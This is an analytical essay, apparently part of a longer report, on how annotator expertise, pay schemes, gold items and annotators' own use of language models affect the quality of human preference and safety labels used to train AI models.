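Miranda and colleagues released MultiPref in 2024. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models that uses the dataset, reports that the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field and that 227 people took part in all.

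### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts' answers with crowdworkers' answers, which could favour either response or call a tie. The two experts on each item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 items where the experts agreed among themselves, as did the crowdworkers. The experts' answer differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these items. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie.

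Jha treats these figures as a measure of how much the choice of annotators matters. But a large gap would appear even if qualifications made no difference. Suppose that every annotator, expert or not, has a 66% chance of giving the most popular answer to an item, a 22% chance of giving the second and a 12% chance of giving the third. Two of them agree with probability

$$0.66^2+0.22^2+0.12^2 \approx 0.50$$

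which is how often MultiPref's experts agreed. Now take two pairs of these annotators, each pair in agreement. The pairs give different answers with probability

$$1-\frac{0.66^4+0.22^4+0.12^4}{(0.66^2+0.22^2+0.12^2)^2} \approx 0.23$$

Chance in who labelled which item could account for nearly all of the 23.6%. It could account for somewhat less if some items are much easier than others, which would leave room for a small difference between the groups.

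MultiPref's individual labels would allow a direct test of whether qualifications matter. Each item has four labels, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. One split compares the experts with the crowdworkers, and the other two compare mixed pairs of one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed pairs disagree with each other as often as the experts disagree with the crowdworkers, qualifications don't matter for these labels.

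Jha also ranked the six language models that wrote the responses, once by the experts' labels and once by the crowdworkers'. The rankings were identical, although the models' win rates shifted with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. This does look larger than luck. Each model appears in about 3,500 pairs. Under the tie-breaking rule that Jha used for the ranking, the groups' labels reversed on 29.8% of all pairs, and on another 15.1% one group called a tie. If these differences were random, the standard deviation would be about

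$$\sqrt{\frac{0.298+0.25\times0.151}{3500}} \approx 0.01$$

or one percentage point. The experts may therefore have had slightly different tastes in models, though six models are few and the tie-breaking rule could have contributed. Jha estimates that a shift of this size would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time, because the models would be closer together.

A second dataset, MT-Bench, makes expertise look less important. Its authors and recruited experts judged the same responses. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different answers 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were well qualified, yet they contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

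Expertise also can't settle a disagreement about what makes a response good. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang et al. examined individual labels from MultiPref and another dataset and sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories. They concluded that most of the disagreement doesn't fit the usual assumption that it is noise.

All these figures are for overall preference. MultiPref's annotators also judged truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and a graduate degree should help most with truthfulness. Comparing the two groups on each criterion would test expertise better than comparing them on overall preference.

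### What specialists agree on

Studies of specialists' safety labels mostly compare specialists with each other. They measure how much specialists agree, but can't show whether crowdworkers would have done worse.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated the responses on eight five-point scales. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between responses), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, below a common minimum of 0.40.

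The lowest figure was for whether a response made the limits of an AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because those responses didn't explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Both knew the medicine, but they disagreed about how an AI should behave. A developer could have prevented most of this disagreement by adding one sentence to the instructions.

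The low correlations overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. When responses are about equally good, small differences between raters outweigh the real differences in quality. The average deviation was about half a point, at 0.60 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for responses that risked punishing behaviour related to ADHD.

Jafari and colleagues also argue that the strictest psychiatrist saw the responses as unusually harmful, because their average scores on the two harm scales were above 4.7. But the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. The first seems likelier, since the responses came from leading commercial models. In that case, this psychiatrist thought the responses were almost harmless but not good enough.

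Specialists can also write the criteria and leave the labelling to others. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were apparently not specialists then reached substantial agreement with one another. Clinicians did not label the same replies, so the raters may have agreed on labels that a clinician would reject.

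Physicians judging narrower questions agree fairly often. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, includes physicians' verdicts on whether a response to a health question meets a particular criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 of these cases, judged by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since the physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.36. In a Japanese adaptation, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. Raw agreement was similar, but kappa was higher, at 0.51, because the verdicts were more evenly balanced.

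Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they judged cases in their own specialty. This was a weak test, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few lenient or strict ones would change little.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding a patient's age or symptoms to a vague question might therefore increase agreement more than hiring a better-qualified physician would. Most of the disagreement would remain, though, because these categories explained only about 3%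 of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

### Tasks with clearer answers

Expertise should be easier to detect when there is a correct answer. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert, students, crowdworkers and a language model on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators marked what a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether it was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the subject.

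Three students and three crowdworkers labelled each sentence, and a majority vote decided the final label. The crowdworkers earned £9 an hour and the students received course credit. The expert was one doctoral student. The team then trained the same models on each group's labels and tested them on 924 sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. The table gives agreement within each group and results for one of the models, LLaMA 3.1. All figures are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missing and extra labels.

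| Labels from | Agreement, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model, easier task | Trained model, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the easier task, the choice of annotators made little difference to the trained model's performance. On the harder one, training on the expert's labels gave a result six points better than training on the crowdworkers' labels. Agreement predicted neither result well. The language model gave almost identical labels across repeated runs, but training on them did not produce the best model.

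The expert had several advantages besides expertise. They started from existing labels, which they had earlier helped to curate, and changed or removed only 102 of 1,435. The same research team set the rules for the test labels. The crowdworkers and students labelled from scratch, and on the harder task a label was kept only if a majority chose exactly the same words. Many correct labels were probably discarded because one person had included an extra word.

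The students' agreement on the easier task was low largely because two students misunderstood it and marked every subject that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. Agreement was about 51 in two of the five batches and between 82 and 85 in the others. The team then added a warning to the crowdworkers' version, so the crowdworkers had clearer instructions than the students.

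Crowdworkers did much worse at rating summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely the crowd's median rating matched expert ratings. For consistency, which usually means whether a summary's facts match its source, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.35 for the crowd and 0.65 for Gemma 3, a Google model. The experts gave mostly high scores for consistency, which makes a high alpha harder to reach, but that was also true for Gemma 3. The crowdworkers also failed to distinguish consistency from the other three criteria, so they may have been rating how much they liked each summary overall.

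Comparing groups by their agreement figures can also mislead if the groups do different tasks. Suppose undergraduates check exam questions for arithmetic errors and reach a kappa of 0.8, while experienced teachers decide which questions would discourage a struggling student and reach 0.7. The undergraduates look more reliable, but their task was easier. Only a study that gave both groups the same task could show which was better at it.

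### Lawyers comparing documents

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the standard was a difference in quality that the researchers had created. They instructed a language model to write excellent, good and intermediate documents for 30 legal tasks, varying qualities such as precision and completeness. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the documents. Eleven did so through their firms' unpaid *pro bono* programmes. The paper values the lawyers' time at $1,000 or $125 an hour, but these are estimates and not what the lawyers were paid.

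When lawyers compared two documents, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents separately against a detailed list of criteria, the higher-level document got the better score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, well within the range for crowdworkers comparing chatbot responses.

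The differences were deliberately subtle, so 66.9% is not necessarily a poor result. A bigger problem is that the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-level document in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without it, they would have picked the higher-level document about

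$$50\% + 0.34 \times 16.9\% \approx 56\%$$

of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work may need more words to cover exceptions, so preferring the longer document isn't always a bias. But no one without legal training took part, and a crowdworker who simply chose the longer document might have done about as well.

### When expertise should help

The case for specialist labels assumes that specialists catch factual errors that others miss, that those errors affect which label is right, and that specialists share the values the model should reflect. All three assumptions are plausible for some safety items, but few items satisfy them all equally well.

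The first premise is the safest, though specialists are less certain than one might expect. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EXPERTQA*, had 484 people with training and at least three years' work experience in their fields check AI answers to questions they had written themselves. They marked just over half of the claims "definitely correct". The models of 2023 made many mistakes, but the researchers suggest that the specialists may also have lacked the time to be sure. (The specialists came from Prolific, the platform where other studies find their crowdworkers, so the two groups overlap.)

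Whether a factual error in a response affects its label depends on what annotators are asked. Suppose two responses explain how to make a toxic gas, and one contains a mistake that would stop the method from working. If asked which response is more harmful, a chemist can see that the mistaken one is less dangerous, but a crowdworker probably can't and might choose wrongly. But if the instructions class any attempt to help as unsafe, both annotators should label both responses "unsafe", so the chemist's knowledge makes no difference.

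Specialists also disagree about which errors matter. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour and still found high agreement hard to achieve. Telling the experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions was a key improvement.

The third premise is the weakest. The three psychiatrists had similar training but different views about what an AI owes its users, and a medical qualification doesn't make any of those views correct. Labelling an offensive joke may require no specialist knowledge. If the label should reflect how the public or the people mentioned in the joke would react, a representative sample of those people is a better choice than a panel of professors.

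| Item | Would a specialist notice more? | Would it change the label? | Do specialists' values suit the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a toxic gas | Yes | In a comparison, but not if all help is unsafe | Yes, few people disagree about the aim |
| Drug dose for a child | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Reply to a suicidal user | Often | Often | Partly, since psychiatrists disagree |
| Offensive joke | Rarely | Rarely | No special claim |
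| Tone of a refusal | No | No | No special claim |

This also helps to explain why comparisons across a whole dataset show so little difference between the groups. Suppose the right label depends on noticing a factual error in 10% of pairs, specialists notice it 90% of the time and crowdworkers 50%, and anyone who misses it guesses. Specialists then label 95% of those pairs correctly and crowdworkers 75%. If the groups do equally well on the other pairs, that 20-point advantage becomes two points across the dataset, which ordinary disagreement could easily hide. In this case, paying specialists to label every pair would be wasteful, but paying them to label only the pairs about drug doses and chemistry could be well worth the money.

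### Crowdworkers compared with models

Another objection to crowdworkers is that language models can match them. In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 responses for how well they supported a user's ability to make their own choices, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.583 between o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, and the average human score, compared with 0.320 between individual workers and the average of the other workers.

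A simple model gives a sense of how large this advantage is. Suppose that each worker's score is what the whole crowd would give on average, plus an independent error whose variance is $e$ times the variance between responses. An average over $m$ workers has a correlation with an average over $n$ others of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+e/m)(1+e/n)}}$$

If we treat alpha as a correlation, which is only roughly right, 0.320 for one worker against 4.2 others implies that $e$ is about 4. The average of six workers would then reach 0.58, so o3 predicted the crowd's average about as well as six crowdworkers together. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.75, because the average of 5.2 ratings still contains errors.

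This is good evidence that o3 can replace a single crowdworker when the goal is to estimate the average opinion of crowdworkers. It doesn't show that o3 judges the responses correctly. Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth and call for specialists, such as teachers, to rate responses about learning. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they inspected its disagreements with people, but they had also written the criteria that o3 was applying.

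A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgement. If 60% of people think a joke is acceptable and 40% don't, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but its labels leave out the minority's view.

The same caution applies to safety labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a model labelled 1,050 exchanges, and all three agreed on 90.3%. The model agreed with the first person more often than the two people agreed with each other. Comparisons are harder for both models and people. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), models matched human raters on 62 to 71% of judgements about which response was safer, and on fewer than 60% when the subject was self-harm.

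Models also label differently from one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three models built to detect unsafe responses, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. One model flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, but more about chemical weapons. Choosing a model to label data therefore raises some of the same questions as choosing people.

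Models also come close to specialists, though the result depends on the sample. On HealthBench's full set of physician verdicts, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.698 for Gemma 4 and 0.672 for the physicians, each measured against the other physicians. On a subset of 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L*, the physicians scored 0.728 and the models no more than 0.674. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found that a model's verdicts on harm in an AI counsellor's replies matched those of two specialists 78 to 87% of the time. Kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, presumably because most of the replies were harmful.

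Jha used MultiPref to compare models with both groups. Three open-weight models judged a sample of its pairs, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gap was smaller when the analysis also included pairs where a model changed its answer after the responses swapped places. Jha suggests, but did not test, that the models had learned crowdworkers' tastes from training on crowdworkers' labels. If so, such a model would look better when checked against other crowdworkers than against experts, even on questions where the experts are right.

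## What incentive models and pay experiments show

Developers pay annotators to read two responses carefully and choose between them, but can't see how much time or effort went into each choice. Most preference labels also have no known correct answer to check them against. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the developer) wants effort from an agent (the annotator) but can't observe it, so has to base pay on something observable.

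### When rushing pays

Suppose an annotator earns 50 cents per item. Careful reading takes three minutes, skimming takes one, and the annotator values their time at $9 an hour, or 15 cents a minute. A careful label uses 45 cents' worth of time and leaves a surplus of 5 cents. A skimmed label uses 15 cents' worth and leaves 35 cents, so the annotator gains 30 cents per item by skimming.

A higher rate doesn't change this. If $r$ is the payment per item, $v$ the value of a minute, and $t_c$ and $t_s$ the minutes for careful and skimmed labels, the gain from skimming is

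$$(r - v\,t_s) - (r - v\,t_c) = v\,(t_c - t_s)$$

A higher rate per item gives annotators no reason to read more carefully if they receive the same payment when they skim. If more items are always waiting, it can make skimming more tempting, because annotators can spend the time they save on more paid items. For example, cutting the time per item from three minutes to one raises the hourly wage from $10 to $30 at 50 cents an item, and from $20 to $60 at $1 an item.

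Developers can reduce the temptation by checking some of the labels. Suppose they compare a share $s$ of the items with a reference label and pay a bonus $b$ for each match. Careful labels match with probability $p_c$ and skimmed ones with probability $p_s$. Careful work then pays better if

$$s\,b\,(p_c - p_s) > v\,(t_c - t_s)$$

The table shows the bonus needed to offset the 30-cent gain if developers check one item in ten. The 63% match rate is how often Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed. The other match rates are assumptions.

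| Reference label | Careful labels that match | Skimmed labels that match | Bonus needed per checked item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question | 90% | 50% | $7.50 |
| Expert's preference | 63% | 50% | $23.08 |
| Gold item with an obvious answer | 97% | 90% | $42.86 |

An expert's preference is a poor reference for checking annotators' work because careful annotators often disagree with it. An obvious gold item is even worse because annotators who skim also get it right.

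Replacing the bonus with a fine for each mismatch would create the same incentive, but careful annotators would pay many of the fines. With an expert's preference as the reference, they would lose an average of

$$0.1 \times 0.37 \times \$23.08 \approx 85 \text{ cents}$$

per item, more than the 50 cents they earn. A bonus avoids this but adds about $1.45 to the cost of each label.

Developers can also threaten to dismiss annotators who do badly on checks, and then the rate of pay does matter. At 50 cents an item, the careful annotator's surplus is 5 cents an item, or $50 over the next 1,000 items. At 60 cents an item, the surplus over those 1,000 items is $150, so the annotator has more to lose by being dismissed.

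### Checking annotators against themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analysed how to monitor and pay annotators when no correct answer exists. In their model, an annotator considers each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks one at random. The annotator chooses $\eta$ after seeing the contract, weighing the expected pay against the effort.

Developers can estimate $\eta$ by having an expert label some of the same pairs, or by showing the annotator some pairs twice. With either method, the chance that two labels match is

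$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how informative each check is. For expert checks, $c$ is high only if most pairs have a clear winner on which the expert and the annotator would agree. For repeated pairs, $c = 1-\delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time.

Testing annotators with repeated pairs can take far fewer checks than comparing them with an expert. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish an annotator who is careful 90% of the time from one who is careful 50% of the time. If $c$ is 0.25 for expert checks, roughly what the *BeaverTails* agreement on helpfulness implies, the two annotators match the expert on 61% and 56% of pairs. If $c$ is 0.9 for repeated pairs, they give the same answer twice on 90.5% and 72.5% of pairs. Keeping the risk of misjudging either annotator to 5% takes about 1,050 expert checks or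 about 46 repeats.

Liu and colleagues estimated how many expert checks four real preference datasets would require, using published preference probabilities or reward models in place of the true preferences. For three of the datasets, even an ideal test needed between 100 and 500 checks per annotator. The hardest was a Peking University safety dataset, in which most pairs had no strongly preferred response. If annotators produce about 1,000 labels a week, a developer who can afford that many checks per annotator each week might as well hire the experts to do the labelling.

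The main theorems concern how much developers lose because they can't observe $\eta$ directly. Liu and colleagues compare two contracts based on $n$ checks. A binary contract pays a base salary plus a bonus if enough labels match. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share that match. The developer's loss, compared with being able to observe $\eta$, shrinks at these rates:

$$\text{binary: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\right) \qquad \text{linear: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{I\,n}\right) \qquad I=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^{*2}}$$

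Here $\eta^*$ is the level of care that is best for the developer after allowing for the cost of paying the annotator. $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one check provides about $\eta$. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the loss shrinks at this rate, up to a constant. Going from 25 checks to 100 divides the loss by about 4 under a linear contract and about 2.4 under a binary one. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the linear contract's rate.

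The loss arises because a careful annotator will sometimes fail a check through bad luck and earn less, and someone who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The theorems assume that annotators dislike risk, that extra care becomes no easier as they become more careful, and that developers gain no more from each further improvement in quality than from the last. They also assume that pay has upper and lower limits, that the best level of care is neither zero nor perfect, and that the checks are independent. If annotators don't mind risk, the loss disappears, because a developer can make pay depend steeply on even a very noisy check.

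In the example above, with $\eta^*$ at 0.9, one repeated pair is as informative as about 36 expert checks. But this advantage depends on careful annotators nearly always repeating their answers. If they repeated only 75% of their choices, one repeated pair would be as informative as about five expert checks. Liu and colleagues assume a $\delta$ of only 0.02 in their main calculation of developers' losses. People probably change their minds most often on close pairs, which are also the pairs where expert checks work worst.

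A bigger problem is that annotators can collect the full bonus without reading the responses. If they always pick the longer one, their repeated judgements will always match. Swapping the order of the responses would catch annotators who always pick the first one, but not those who go by length. Paying for self-consistency could therefore turn random errors into systematic ones, which don't average out. Liu and colleagues did not test their contracts on real annotators, so the size of this effect is unknown.

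### Gold items for harmlessness

In a second paper, the same four researchers and a fifth studied gold items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a more general model in which a parameter $\theta$ describes how careful the annotator is. One version adapts the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

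At $\theta=1$ this is the usual formula, and at $\theta=0$ the annotator is guessing. If the responses' scores differ by 2, a fully committed annotator ($\theta=1$) picks the better one 88% of the time. An annotator with $\theta=0.5$ picks it 73% of the time, so they still get most of the easy pairs right.

The developer estimates $\theta$ from answers to $n$ gold items, choosing the value that makes those answers most probable, and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The main theorem is that some contract of this kind leads the annotator to choose the developer's preferred level of care, with

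$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{pass or fail}) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\right)$$

and that no such contract can guarantee a faster rate in every case. When good annotators nearly always pass, this variance is almost the same as their chance of failing.

That chance falls surprisingly slowly as the developer adds gold items. It would fall exponentially if annotators' effort were fixed, but as the test becomes more accurate, annotators can take slightly less care and still expect to pass. This leaves them close to the threshold, where bad luck can make them fail. The proof uses assumptions about effort and risk similar to the first paper's, and some technical conditions on the probability model. It also requires annotators to treat gold items like any other item.

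Liu and colleagues conclude that gold items should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. They suggest choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, perhaps with experts making the final selection. In most of the six datasets they tried, when they took the tenth of pairs on which the model was most confident, its choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time. But they had first removed from the safety dataset every pair whose responses were both safe or both unsafe, which probably removed many of the hardest comparisons.

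In a small test on Prolific, ninety annotators each compared nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold items, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the annotators saw gold items that looked like ordinary pairs, while the other half saw the same items with an added instruction about which response to choose.

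| Gold items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, annotators who passed | Accuracy, annotators who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary-looking gold items are better at identifying good annotators. The result is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points with 45 people in each group answering seven questions.

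At least one of the instructed items was also flawed. In it, a user asked how to make an ex feel bad on social media, and annotators were told to choose the response that explained how. Anyone who instead followed the main instruction to choose the safer response would have lost the bonus.

Everyone in the test was offered the same pay, so the test can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The gold items may only identify people who were already careful, which would still help in deciding whose labels to keep.

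Gold items for harmlessness are hard to write because when the right answer is certain, annotators can usually find it by skimming, as when one response is a refusal and the other gives instructions for smuggling weapons. Closer pairs require careful reading, but reasonable people disagree about them. In one of the ordinary pairs from the Prolific test, a user asks how to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response says there is no legal way, and the other mentions public-domain works and educational use. Liu and colleagues considered the answers to the ordinary pairs relatively clear, but an annotator could defend either choice here.

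The most useful gold items would have an answer that is clear to careful readers but that skimmers miss. For example, a response might open with a refusal and then give dangerous instructions in its third paragraph. If careful annotators got this right 95% of the time and skimmers only 30%, the bonus needed in the earlier example would fall to about $4.62. But someone has to write these items by hand and keep replacing them as annotators learn to recognise them. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold items, because annotators can find ways around a small set.

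### Experiments that varied pay

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned different rates or forms of pay to people producing preference or safety labels. The closest evidence comes from other tasks on crowd platforms, most of which have correct answers.

Mason and Watts (2009) varied pay on Mechanical Turk. According to Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, people who earned more completed more tasks but did no better on each one. The simple model of per-item pay predicts this, but Mason and Watts instead suggested that people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated. However, a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

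Ho and colleagues ran several larger experiments on the same platform. The base payment was 50 cents except where the table shows otherwise.

| Task | Workers | Extra pay | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 typos in an article | 1,000 | $1 for everyone, or $1 for finding 75% of the typos other workers found | 1.3 more typos with either |
| The same, with different bonuses | 451 | 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 for reaching 75% | 1.4 more typos per extra dollar |
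| Judge whether 20 pairs of images are identical | 800 invited | Base of $1.50, a surprise $1, or $1 for 80% correct | Better with any extra pay, and best with the accuracy bonus |
| Transcribe handwriting | 220 | $1 for 90% correct | No clear effect |
| Transcribe speech with heavy accents | 400 | $1 for 80%, 85% or 90% correct | No clear effect |

Paying every worker an extra dollar helped them find typos as much as the accuracy bonus did, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues attribute this to workers' fear of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject poor work and pay nothing for it, so a worker with more money at stake has more reason to be careful. When they guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one typo, workers with no accuracy bonus found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer typos. Earlier studies may have found no effect because their tasks were easy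 or their instructions made it clear how much work was enough.

The accuracy bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it. Payments averaged 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone received the extra dollar.

The effect of a bonus also depended on its target. Bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the typos that other workers found both seemed to help, though the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. A 100% target had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those with the 25% target, although 25% of the 20 typos is also five. Workers with the 25% target didn't know how many typos there were, and may have kept looking to be safe.

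*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that larger bonuses improved neither quality nor effort. But Ho and colleagues point out that all its bonuses were at least four times the one-cent base payment. Even the smallest may therefore have been enough to get people's best work, and the study had no group without a bonus for comparison. Quality and effort did rise or fall with the bonus when it changed between two tasks. If this holds for annotators, cutting their pay could do more damage than keeping it at a constant low rate. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of AI-assisted decision-making, also cautions that large bonuses may not produce better work and recommends piloting a payment scheme.

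Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes, and two stood out, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One penalised workers who disagreed with others. The other, called Bayesian truth serum, is designed to reward answers that turn out to be more common than people predict. Each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. Developers could use either scheme for preference labels because neither requires a known correct answer, but penalising disagreement gives annotators a reason to report what they think others will choose instead of what they prefer.

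In the experiment closest to AI training data, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 annotators to label images using clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. Within each group, some earned a flat £4.50 and others could earn £3 more for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3%, while clear rules raised it by 14% compared with vague standards. Annotators with both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%, and the slowest, at 3.4 seconds per image. Laux and colleagues found that clear rules raised accuracy more cost-efficiently than the bonus. Labels for *BeaverTails* also improved after the team clarified the task, with no reported change in pay.

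Several reviews have pooled incentive experiments from outside crowdsourcing. Laux and colleagues report that meta-analyses up to 2022 consistently found that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work, but had conflicting results for interesting work. An older review of 74 papers, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that incentives help when more effort leads to better results.

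Ho and colleagues suspect that bonuses helped with typos and images but not with transcription because only the first two tasks were "effort-responsive", meaning that more effort leads to better work. Workers who spent longer on those two tasks did better, while those who spent longer transcribing did not. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, and accuracy of 95% left little room to improve. With the accented speech, people may have been unable to make out the words.

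Preference labelling probably includes some judgements that improve with effort and some that do not. Checking whether a link exists or a drug dose is right resembles proofreading, so a bonus might well help. More effort will not reveal a correct choice between two polite refusals. Better pay, like expertise, would therefore probably improve some labels much more than others.

Testing this directly would be fairly cheap. If annotators match an expert on 63% of pairs, a developer would need about 4,000 labels in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 66%. These would cost roughly $6,000 in total if one group earns 50 cents per label and the other $1. Expert labels would add to the cost, and the study would need to be larger if annotators differ a lot in accuracy.

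### Annotators who use language models

Annotators who want to save effort can paste both responses into a language model, ask which is safer and copy the answer. If the model matches the reference as often as a careful person does, $p_c - p_s$ is zero and no bonus for matching will make careful reading pay better. If it matches more often, the bonus rewards using the model. Repeating pairs to check consistency won't catch this, since a model usually gives similar answers each time.

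Per-item pay should encourage annotators to use AI models, because they keep any time they save. But no study seems to have compared model use under per-item and hourly pay. Hourly workers may also want to save effort. Managers at GlobalLogic told raters to use Gemini.

The best recent estimates of how often paid online workers use AI come from surveys rather than labelling. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people a fixed $1.25 each for a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. On the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They can't be sure that everyone they flagged used AI, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working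 together.

Pay can't explain the gap, since both platforms offered the same amount. But the gap does suggest that the older Mechanical Turk experiments would be hard to repeat there. A bonus for finding typos might now go mostly to people who paste the article into a chatbot.

The participants Xu and Malkin flagged also took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some may have been saving mental effort instead of time, or doing something else while the survey was open. This is a problem for projects that use completion times to detect cheating. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a model,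 and 28 of those had treated unusually fast completion as a sign.

The 44% is a share of researchers, not of crowdworkers, and some of the other researchers may have missed it. More experienced researchers were more likely to notice it. Of the 44 who found such answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without any special treatment.

Xu and Malkin tried two ways of discouraging AI use. On Prolific, they flagged none of the 50 people they had asked not to use it, compared with 4 of the 50 they hadn't asked. The difference could easily be chance, but asking is easy. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, though they had to measure it differently. The block also gave participants no reason to do the work themselves. After it was added, 29% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and some participants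 seem to have tampered with the page to get around it.

Companies rely on audits and dismissal. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors check the contractors' work for AI shortcuts. These audits are easier for writing tasks. Xu and Malkin could look for pasted text, and answers pasted from a chatbot tend to be longer and more polished. Xu and Malkin also found that 80% of the people they flagged described the shape of a red ball as a "sphere" or "spherical", while most others called it round or a circle.

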